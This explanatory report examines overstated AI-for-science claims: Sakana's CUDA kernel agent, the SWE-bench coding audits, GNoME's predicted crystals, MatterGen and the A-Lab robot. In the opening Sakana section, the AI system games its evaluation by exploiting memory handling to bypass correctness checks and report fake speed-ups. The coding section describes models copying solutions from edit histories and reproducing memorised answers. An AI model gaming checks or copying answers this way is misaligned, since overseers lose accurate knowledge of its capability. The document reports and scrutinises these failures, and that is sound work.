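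Sakana claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported smaller typical gains in the company's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*. They reported that 186 of 250 kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard version, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186 and 1.34 times across all 250 tasks. Only a few operations showed gains of 50 times or more, so Sakana's claim would have been misleading even if every measurement had been right.

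The system used several language models to propose kernels and an automatic check to compare each kernel's output with PyTorch's. It timed the kernels that passed and gave the models up to five of them, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round. This process favours good programming, but also anything else that makes a kernel appear correct and fast. For example, a kernel that skips the computation and still passes the check will usually be faster than a legitimate one.

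Sakana knew of this risk. Before the announcement, it had thrown out some results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. But the evaluation code also handled memory in a way that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A Twitter user found the exploit by examining some of the kernels Sakana had released, as Import AI (2025) reported on 24 February.

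By that date, four days after the technical report, Sakana had confirmed the fault. "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers," the company wrote. It said that it had made the evaluation code more robust and would revise the paper, and that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that, based on preliminary results, the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, or up to twice as fast, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

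Seven months later, the company measured how much such exploits can add. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system, with newer language models, on 200 of the original tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speed-ups had reached 50 to 120 times.

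A few such results can distort an average. If 98 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as before and 2 appear to run 80 times as fast, the average is about 3.1, but the median is still 1.5. The September figures do not directly correct the February ones, because the models and the set of tasks had changed. They do support a much smaller claim than the original headline, which is that the system could produce faster kernels, though usually not by a factor of ten.

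Some of the weaknesses were in the tasks of KernelBench, the public benchmark Sakana had used. In one kind of flawed task, the correct output is nearly the same for every input, so a program can pass by returning a constant. The benchmark's developers later repaired many tasks and published a simple way to catch impossible results in Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and an Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second. The multiplication therefore needs at least 0.14 milliseconds, and a kernel that appears to finish sooner cannot have done the work. This check works even if nobody knows how the kernel passed the test.

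Sakana's released kernels are still useful to other researchers, but they need screening. For a comparison on 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes the fastest supposedly correct Sakana kernel for each problem and checks whether it games the test or merely calls PyTorch. If it does either, the paper moves on to the next-fastest kernel.

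### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Faulty tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that had become a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI had created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review problems from an older benchmark and remove the faulty ones.

Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in a real open-source project. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the change, then writes its own solution. It succeeds only if the new code passes tests the model isn't given. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

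OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

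The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to appear. That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time. The audit did not examine the problems that o3 solved reliably, where tests that accept bad solutions would be easier to miss.

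Some models had passed tests that looked almost impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems with such tests, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description never clearly specified. The model's reasoning showed that it had taken the parameter from the project's release notes, which were presumably in its training data.

OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 prompt three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized about each problem. All three reproduced the original human solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the material, but they don't measure how much this raised their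 scores.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Overly strict tests reject valid solutions that differ from the original, but a model that has memorised the original can pass them by reproducing the names and features they require. A comparison between two models may therefore favour the one that was trained on more of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

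These faults could also raise or lower scores. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and could let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must have come from tasks that the reviewers considered faulty, even if the model solved every sound one. A model could have passed faulty tasks because the tests were too lax, because it guessed what they required or because it had seen the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI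 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

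## GNoME's predicted crystals and the count of new materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered 2.2 million new crystals, based on calculations rather than laboratory samples. Its system, GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), uses neural networks to predict which arrangements of atoms would be stable. DeepMind counted about 380,000 of the crystals as stable and found that other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently.

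Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, called the result an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". By their count, experiments had yielded about 20,000 stable crystals, earlier calculations had raised the total to 48,000, and GNoME raised it to 421,000, almost nine times as many. Merchant and Cubuk (2023) went further in DeepMind's publicity for the work, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. They equated the 2.2 million predicted crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge and wrote that GNoME had multiplied the number of "technologically viable materials".

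### The convex hull

In these calculations, a crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by splitting into other substances. Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB. Pure A and pure B each have an energy of 0, and AB has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom.

On a graph of energy against the share of B, the convex hull is the lowest chain of straight lines connecting these points, like a string pulled tight beneath them. Each line gives the energy of a mixture of the two substances at its ends. The compound A3B is one-quarter B, which puts it halfway between pure A and AB, so the hull there is at −0.25. Researchers then calculate:

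energy above the hull = energy of the candidate − energy of the hull at the same composition

| Candidate | Its energy | Hull | Energy above the hull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B, first structure | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 | Fails, because a mixture of A and AB has less energy |
| A3B, second structure | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.02 | Stable, and sets a new hull |
| A2B, against the old hull | −0.34 | −0.333 | −0.007 | Appears stable |
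| A2B, against the new hull | −0.34 | −0.347 | +0.007 | Fails |

DeepMind gave two totals because it compared the structures with two different hulls. All 2.2 million lay below the hull calculated from earlier databases, but only 381,000 remained on the final hull, which also took the other new structures into account. GNoME's discoveries also displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable. Merchant and colleagues acknowledged that later discoveries could displace theirs too.

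### How GNoME searched

The researchers generated most candidates by replacing some or all atoms of one element in known crystals with atoms of another. This produced more than a billion structures. They also started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula.

Neural networks then estimated the energy of each candidate. They treat a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and lines between nearby atoms. The researchers kept candidates with a predicted energy no more than 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. They calculated the energy of the best of these with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons, and compared it with the hull. The DFT results became training data for the next round, and the stable crystals became starting points for new candidates.

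Over six rounds, the share of tested structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from less than 6% to more than 80%. For candidates that started from a chemical formula, it rose from less than 3% to 33%. Both rates measure how often GNoME's fast predictions agreed with slower DFT calculations, so they don't measure how often a chemist could make the crystal.

The slower calculation was necessary because most candidates lie close to the hull. Even accurate energy predictions can misclassify many unstable crystals as stable, according to Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for such models. GNoME's final networks had an average error of 0.011 eV per atom, enough to reverse either conclusion about A2B's stability in the example.

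DFT has errors of its own, so Merchant and colleagues repeated some calculations with a more accurate version called r2SCAN. About 84% of the two- and three-element crystals they tested remained stable, as did 87% of the four-element crystals. Roughly one in seven would therefore drop out, compared with one in ten for the Materials Project, the public database on which they first trained GNoME. A reply in the forum thread *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer* described plans to add about 119,000 of the 381,000 crystals to that database, those initially found stable with r2SCAN. The other 262,000 did not necessarily fail, since some may not have had the second calculation.

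The 736 matches are the strongest evidence that GNoME can find real crystals, because they came from other people's experiments and the researchers had frozen their source databases in 2021. Merchant and Cubuk wrote that the matches showed the predictions "accurately reflect reality", but 736 successes cannot show that without a count of failures. The matches make up about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted crystals, and chemists have not tried to make most of the rest.

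### What the energy calculation leaves out

The hull compares perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, while chemists usually make such compounds at high temperatures. There, the stable form is the one with the lowest free energy:

F = E − TS

E is the energy, T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy, which is higher when the atoms have more possible arrangements. Higher temperatures therefore favour crystal disorder, in which atoms of different elements are spread at random over the same sites instead of each element having its own sites.

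Suppose that two similar metals, in equal amounts, fill half of the sites in a crystal. Keeping them in separate positions lowers the energy by 0.01 eV per atom, so the ordered version is more stable at absolute zero. Random mixing adds an entropy of k ln 2 for each shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000°C, this lowers the free energy of the disordered version by about 0.038 eV per atom, nearly four times the energy saved by ordering. In this simple model, the ordered version would be more stable only below about 60°C, when the atoms of most such solids can barely move. A chemist who tried to make the predicted ordered crystal would probably get the disordered one.

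A crystal's position on the hull also doesn't show how to make it. Some crystals on the hull may be impossible to make by any known route, while diamond exists even though graphite has a lower energy. A stable crystal isn't necessarily useful either. Merchant and colleagues listed disorder, atomic vibrations, competing structures and whether the crystals could be made as open problems. The phrase "technologically viable" in the publicity did not reflect any of these problems.

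### Novelty, credibility and utility

Just over four months after the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) assessed whether the predictions were novel, credible and useful. Cheetham and Seshadri, both experimental materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, an online archive, and picked ten more at random from the full released list of 384,870 stable structures. They compared these with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of crystals measured in laboratories.

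The critics counted a compound as novel only if it was more than a trivial extension of a known one. In their view, K3Nd(AsO4)2 did not qualify, because it is nearly identical to K3Nd(PO4)2, a laser material from the 1970s with phosphorus in place of arsenic. They found a known counterpart, usually with higher symmetry, for all ten entries in the random sample. Ten is a small sample, but if it was truly random, at least about 70% of the list should have such a counterpart.

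This 70% of the list may still have value, because Cheetham and Seshadri regard new compositions within known structure types as an important goal of chemistry. Deciding whether a particular substitution is trivial also takes expert judgement, and other chemists might decide differently.

They judged a compound's credibility by whether anyone could make it. TbSmF30 has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and its predicted structure contains whole fluorine molecules, which they had not seen in any known fluoride. They suspected that such entries arose because a gas is difficult to handle in the energy calculation. Robert Palgrave of University College London gave a simpler example, H2O11, in 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* He thought most high school students would recognise it as wrong.

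A more common problem was that GNoME predicted ordered arrangements of atoms that were unlikely to occur. In TbSmSeO2, it put terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the two to mix across those sites, which would give the compound the same structure as La2SeO2, known since 1960.

Separating similar atoms usually makes a crystal less symmetrical, so this pattern should appear across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side. They account for about a third of the structures. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it covers about 1% of crystals. This comparison is stronger evidence than the hand-picked examples because it uses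 every entry, though it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries containing scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, actinium and protactinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of natural actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, bringing the radioactive share to about 11% of entries. Few people could use these compounds, though the calculations for them may be sound.

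Merchant and colleagues offered some evidence of possible uses, including 528 potential lithium-ion conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri found these encouraging but objected to ingredients such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to make the compound too unstable for a battery.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined GNoME's predicted crystals in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds" in the list, although they expected it to contain some. They considered the general approach sound and many of the compositions credible.

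### DeepMind's reply and the word "materials"

DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It said that using known structures with different elements was intentional and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials. The company now called its results "candidate materials", a more careful description than the one in its publicity, and did not mention the phrase "technologically viable" in its statement.

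The disagreement is partly about what the word "material" means. Cheetham and Seshadri call a compound a material only once it has shown some function. By that definition, GNoME had found no new materials, even if every prediction was correct. The Materials Project uses the word more loosely, for calculated crystals as well as real ones. Experiments can't settle which usage is right, but calling 380,000 crystals "technologically viable" is a factual claim under either definition, and DeepMind had no evidence for it.

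Critics argued that many of the ordered structures GNoME predicted would not form, a claim chemists can test one compound at a time. Apart from odd cases such as TbSmF30, the critics did not dispute the energies that DFT gave for those structures.

Disorder also affects the number of discoveries. Filling three equivalent metal sites in a known crystal with any of 15 nearly interchangeable elements, such as yttrium and the rare earths, gives 680 formulas: 15 with one of the elements, 210 with two and 455 with three. The 665 mixed formulas are distinct compounds if each element keeps to its own sites. If the elements share sites at random, most chemists would see these formulas as members of one family of mixtures, and anyone could add thousands more by changing the proportions.

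Some researchers doubt that the size of the list matters much. Cheetham told 404 Media that he would not comb through more than two million compositions to find a material for a particular job. In MIT's *New tool makes generative AI models more likely to create breakthrough materials*, the physicist Mingda Li says, "We just need one really good material." His group steers generative models towards structures that can produce quantum properties, and it made two of the resulting compounds in the laboratory.

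### How many of the crystals would be disordered

Cheetham and Seshadri thought that established methods for modelling disorder took too much computing to apply to hundreds of thousands of crystals. In October 2025, a group led by Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth offered a quick way to flag crystals that are likely to be disordered. The group's paper, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh et al., 2025), estimated that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would probably be disordered.

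Researchers trained a neural network on measured crystals from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). They excluded crystals measured at unusual temperatures or pressures and those with partly empty sites, which left 118,684 entries. In 35% of these, different elements shared a site. The network learned to predict such sharing from the chemical formula alone. It was right for 90% of the crystals in the test set, compared with 65% for assuming that no crystal had shared sites.

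Jakob and colleagues then applied the network to 554,054 GNoME structures that lie on the hull or within 0.001 eV per atom of it, a larger set than the 381,000 in DeepMind's headline. The 84% figure counts every compound the network gave at least a 50% chance of disorder. Raising the threshold to 70% kept false alarms on the test set just below 5% and reduced the figure only to 80%. For the Materials Project, excluding crystals already in the ICSD, the figure was 47% at the 50% threshold and 39% at the 70% threshold.

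False alarms at the rate seen in the test cannot explain the result. Even if the network had identified every disordered crystal and wrongly flagged 5% of the ordered ones, the true share of disordered crystals would still be about 79%. The larger concern is that the network was trained on ordinary laboratory crystals and may work less well on GNoME's unusual compositions, which Jakob and colleagues warn makes their estimate considerably uncertain.

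The 90% accuracy may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers split the ICSD entries at random, and many entries shared a formula with another, so some test formulas probably also appeared in the training data. Merchant and colleagues had avoided this form of data leakage by keeping all structures with the same formula on one side of their split.

Outside evidence gives the estimate some support. The network flagged nine of the ten compounds that Cheetham and Seshadri had picked at random, although the two researchers' verdicts on those compounds were expert opinion rather than laboratory results. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) used a different model to predict which GNoME structures chemists could make. About 70% of the four-element structures predicted to be makeable contained at least three metals, including two of similar size, which makes disorder possible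 but not certain.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. It searched experimental records for disordered versions of 50,000 GNoME structures and found matches for 0.73%. The two results are compatible, because this method can detect a disordered version only if somebody has already made and recorded it. The paper presents its figure as a lower bound and notes that many other GNoME structures have plausible disordered relatives.

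GNoME's search method may have made disorder more likely. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their 381,000 stable structures to partial substitution, in which a new element replaces only some of the atoms of an old one. If the two elements are similar, they may share sites. Jakob and colleagues point to the many compounds with four or more elements and to DeepMind's decision to skip compositions in existing databases. Since those databases drew heavily on ordered crystals, skipping their compositions left a larger share of formulas prone to disorder.

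A disordered compound can still be new and useful. Jakob and colleagues say that the ordered version can give a rough idea of the disordered compound's properties, and they call GNoME's database an invaluable resource. Their estimate undermines the claim that DeepMind found 381,000 separate stable crystals, but it does not mean that 80% of the formulas are impossible to make.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

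By the time of that estimate, Microsoft had run into the same problem with a single compound. In January 2025, it introduced MatterGen, which starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually refines it into a crystal with requested properties. The company announced in *MatterGen* that its partners in Shenzhen had made "a novel material, TaCr2O6", which MatterGen had designed, with the caveat that the tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered.

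MatterGen also used a looser definition of stability than GNoME. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) counted a structure as stable if it was no more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. The A3B candidate at −0.20 would pass under this rule. Of the 1,024 structures tested, 75% met the definition, but only 3% lay below the hull of the largest reference set. A wider margin is defensible, since some real materials lie above the hull, but the two systems' totals of "stable" crystals are therefore not comparable.

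Zeni and colleagues knew of the debate over disorder. They wrote a program to recognise when ordered structures were versions of the same disordered crystal, and checked MatterGen's output against 117,652 disordered ICSD entries, but TaCr2O6 still passed as new.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argued that MatterGen's compound belonged to a family of tantalum-chromium oxides that chemists had reported in 1971. In this family, the two metals share the same sites in varying proportions. MatterGen's reference data included the version with equal amounts of each metal, and its training data included ordered versions of that same compound. MatterGen's version had twice as much chromium as tantalum, which may be why the program did not match it to the known versions.

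Juelsholt then reanalysed the X-ray measurements that Microsoft had released. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated share of each metal. Without this assumption, he estimated that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in MatterGen's design and 50% in the known compound. He cautions that his figure could also be wrong, because he had to guess a correction for the X-ray instrument.

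The compound's properties did not set it apart from the known one either. Microsoft had asked for a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals, and its partners measured 169. According to Juelsholt, earlier work had found 181 for the known compound, which is closer to the target.

Juelsholt's subtitle, which says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", is too strong for this example. He acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact composition before, and that chemists disagree on whether a new point in a known family counts as a new material. Among MatterGen's other public predictions, he could identify no known compounds except some iron-based oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already described as probably ordered versions of disordered crystals. He did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical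 Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review, presents his reanalysis as an argument rather than a settled result, but agrees that disorder remains a difficult problem for such models.

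## The A-Lab robot's claim to have made new compounds

In November 2023, *Nature* published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. These were real powders, whereas GNoME's crystals were calculations. Other chemists disputed what the compounds were and whether they were new. In January 2026, the journal published a correction that changed the count to 36 of 57 and removed "novel" from the title.

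### Why some accounts give 43 compounds

On its own, the A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 58 target compounds. The researchers retried 11 of these, either using a hotter furnace or regrinding the product by hand and heating it again. This produced two more compounds, Mg3NiO4 and Y3Ga3In2O12, raising the total to 43 (74%).

Szymanski and colleagues also gave a success rate of 78%, or 43 out of 55, by leaving out three failed targets whose predicted stability they had come to doubt. They had some reason for doubt, since every attempt at La5Mn5O16, for example, produced LaMnO3, a familiar compound that the calculations wrongly rated as very unstable. But they presented their success rate as evidence that such calculations can identify compounds chemists can make, so a wrong prediction should count as a failure.

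The A-Lab also needed some human help. Staff loaded the powders and containers before each run, and they had to step in when faults occurred, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. The rate of such faults averaged about 3.9% over a year and a half.

### Where the targets came from

All 58 of the A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, although press accounts often merged the A-Lab with GNoME and implied that the robot was working through DeepMind's list. The researchers searched the Materials Project for crystals that had no entry in the ICSD and lay on the convex hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. They removed compositions that appeared in two large collections of published results, which left 432 candidates. They calculated that 146 of these would be stable in air, and chose 58 for which they could easily get the ingredients.

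DeepMind's own database served only as a cross-check on stability, so the A-Lab's results do not test GNoME's 381,000 predictions. Ekin Dogus Cubuk and Amil Merchant, who had also worked on GNoME, carried out this check and co-authored the A-Lab paper.

### How the A-Lab made and checked a compound

For each target, a language model trained on published recipes looked for similar compounds and suggested up to five sets of ingredients. Another model, trained on heating data from the same literature, predicted the heating temperature. Robot arms then mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. Software estimated which compounds the sample contained and in what proportions. If the target made up half or less of the product, a planning program used the results so far to choose another recipe.

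The most convincing success was CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate. According to Szymanski and colleagues' supplementary notes, the first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100°C. At 800°C, the same ingredients formed two simpler phosphates, which would release very little energy by reacting to form the target. The program therefore tried new combinations of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate compound, which would release almost ten times as much energy in forming the target. At 1,000°C, this combination gave a product that was 75% target.

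Of the 41 reported successes, 35 came from the recipes based on the literature and did not need this second stage. Only 37% of the 355 recipes worked, however, so the high success rate for targets depended on trying several recipes for each one.

### What an X-ray pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and each layer reflects a little of an X-ray beam. At most angles, the reflections from different layers cancel out. They reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law:

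nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. A powder contains tiny crystals that point in every direction, so the instrument records a series of peaks at different angles. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers. Their heights depend on which atoms are in which places, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

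To test a proposed structure, software calculates the diffraction pattern that structure should produce and compares it with the measured pattern. It then adjusts details such as the size of the crystal's repeating unit and the amount of each compound in the sample until the two patterns match as closely as possible. Chemists call this Rietveld refinement. A close match does not prove that the structure is right, since different structures can have almost identical patterns. If the right structure is not among the options, the software will still fit a wrong one as closely as it can.

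In the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals containing the same elements first proposed which compounds were present in each sample. A second program, trained with a reward for reducing the mismatch in few steps, then carried out the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained this program on just eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li2MnO3, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab's targets were much more varied and included 33 elements. When the automatic fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand.

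Crystal disorder makes identification harder. An ordered crystal's X-ray diffraction pattern can have peaks that a disordered one's lacks, or peaks of different heights, but the difference is small if the metals have similar numbers of electrons. Tin has 50 and antimony has 51, so the pattern is almost the same whether they occupy separate sites or share sites at random.

### What the critics found

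Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave, who had also criticised GNoME, raised objections soon after the paper appeared. In March 2024, just over three months after publication, their group published a detailed analysis of all 43 compounds, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They noted that in seven cases the target made up less than half of the product, and they sorted the problems with the other 36 into four types.

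| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit was too poor to support a conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Some compounds had more than one problem, and only CaFe2P2O9 had none.

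Mg3NiO4, one of the two compounds finished by hand, shows how the critics reasoned. In the predicted crystal, nickel and magnesium have separate sites, and layers that are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers that contain only magnesium. (Each layer also contains oxygen.) The pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. With X-rays of 1.54 ångströms, a common laboratory wavelength, Bragg's law gives

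sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183

so θ is about 10.56°. Patterns usually plot twice this angle, which puts the peak at about 21.1°.

This peak appears only if the nickel and magnesium are ordered. At that angle, reflections from neighboring layers oppose each other. If the two metals share sites at random, every layer has the same average composition, and the reflections cancel completely. In the ordered crystal, the layers with nickel reflect more strongly because nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so the reflections cancel only partly and a peak remains. The A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1°. The structure file that Szymanski and colleagues supplied with their results also showed the two metals sharing sites, unlike the structure they had set out to make.

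The sample probably contained the right proportions of the two metals. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms long in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In mixtures, the length changes roughly in proportion to the composition, so the sample's 4.203 ångströms implies that about 26% of its metal atoms were nickel, close to the intended 25%. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixture of the two oxides, a kind chemists had studied for years.

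In other cases, the X-ray data could not show whether the compound was ordered. MgTi2NiO6 should give almost the same pattern whether its magnesium and nickel are ordered or not, and the A-Lab's measurements fitted the known disordered version well. For MgV4Cu3O14, the peak that would have revealed the ordering lies at 9.3°, but the scan started at 10°. Five of the compounds were related to Naples yellow, a lead-antimony pigment, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

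Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab project had produced three of its targets, a success rate of 5%. Others had already reported all three, so the critics concluded that the project had discovered no new materials. Their table marks a fourth compound, MgTi4(PO4)6, as correctly identified but already known, though they did not include it in the 5%.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for some compounds than for others. The missing peak is direct evidence against an ordered form of Mg3NiO4. For MgTi2NiO6, the critics showed only that a known compound explains the data equally well. They argued that anyone claiming a new material has to rule out such explanations. That is a reasonable standard, but failing to meet it does not prove that the predicted crystal was absent. The critics also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which they acknowledged reduced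 the quality of the data. They said that others might improve on their fits, and they did not publish alternative fits for all 43 compounds.

The critics judged novelty by the date of publication, which matters for CaFe2P2O9. According to Szymanski and colleagues, this compound was first reported, as a natural mineral called crocobelonite, after they submitted their paper in May 2023. They could reasonably have believed it was new when they made it.

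### The authors' reply and Nature's correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group conceded after the first objections that the A-Lab's analysis did not meet human standards. The group maintained that the system "offers a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made", and that chemists could then improve the recipe and study the product in more detail. It also said that the compounds were new to the A-Lab. The critics replied that the data had not proved the predicted substances could be made, and that the phrase "novel materials" in the paper's title was highly misleading if the compounds were new only to the robot.

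Nature published the correction on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote in *Author Correction* that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

That explanation does not fit the original paper very well. Szymanski and colleagues did describe the targets as new to the lab, but in the same sentence they wrote that 52 of the 58 "have no previous synthesis reports, to the best of our knowledge". In the methods section, they described how they had checked the targets against published experiments and admitted that the checks were not exhaustive. They were therefore making a claim about the scientific literature as well as the software's training data.

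For the correction, the researchers refitted the original X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers assessed the results. The researchers reported no new measurements of the samples. They confirmed 36 of the A-Lab's successes and classed four as inconclusive because each target's pattern was too similar to those of known compounds. They also removed Zn2Cr3FeO8, which they had mistakenly included in the training data. Leeman and colleagues had traced its exact composition to a report from 1970.

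| | November 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made by the A-Lab | 17 | 17 |
| Made, including two finished by hand | 43 (74%) | 38 (67%) |
| The same, leaving out three doubtful predictions | 43 of 55 (78%) | 38 of 54 (70%) |
| Recipes that worked | 37% | 30% |

The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The copy on PubMed Central, a free archive of research papers, still has the claim that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds" in its one-line summary.

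In the corrected text, Szymanski and colleagues concede that the automated analysis may not identify mixtures conclusively and that many samples contained prominent by-products. They maintain that the analysis usually identifies the main compound correctly, which is what the planning program needs to choose the next recipe. They also stand by their broader conclusion that autonomous laboratories can greatly speed up materials research.

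The critics praised the A-Lab's automation and choice of recipes, and they did not dispute the speed of its robots, which tested about 21 recipes a day. But Leeman and colleagues warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people still have to analyse the results. Every reported success had to be refitted by hand, which supports that concern, although better software could make this unnecessary.

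### What the corrected count means

The correction and the critics' table each list 36 compounds, but the lists differ. The critics' table includes the two compounds finished by hand and the deleted Zn2Cr3FeO8, but leaves out the seven whose samples contained less than half the target compound.

The two groups also use different criteria for whether a target was made. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains it in ordered or partly disordered form. They point out that databases of calculated crystals describe every compound as ordered, because the calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom on a site. They had already stated in their original methods section that disordered versions could count, and the correction moved this rule into the main text.

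The rule is reasonable if the aim is to test whether chemists can make a predicted composition, but it does not support a claim of discovery when the disordered version is already known. Leeman and colleagues reject the rule altogether because the arrangement of the atoms can change a compound's magnetic and electrical properties.

The choice of rule for counting successes explains much of the gap between 36 and three. For example, the critics' analysis of the Ba2ZrSnO6 sample found leftover ingredients, a simpler barium-tin oxide and 21% by weight of a known compound in which zirconium and tin share sites. That compound has the same composition as the target, so it would count as the target under the A-Lab authors' rule, but not as a discovery.

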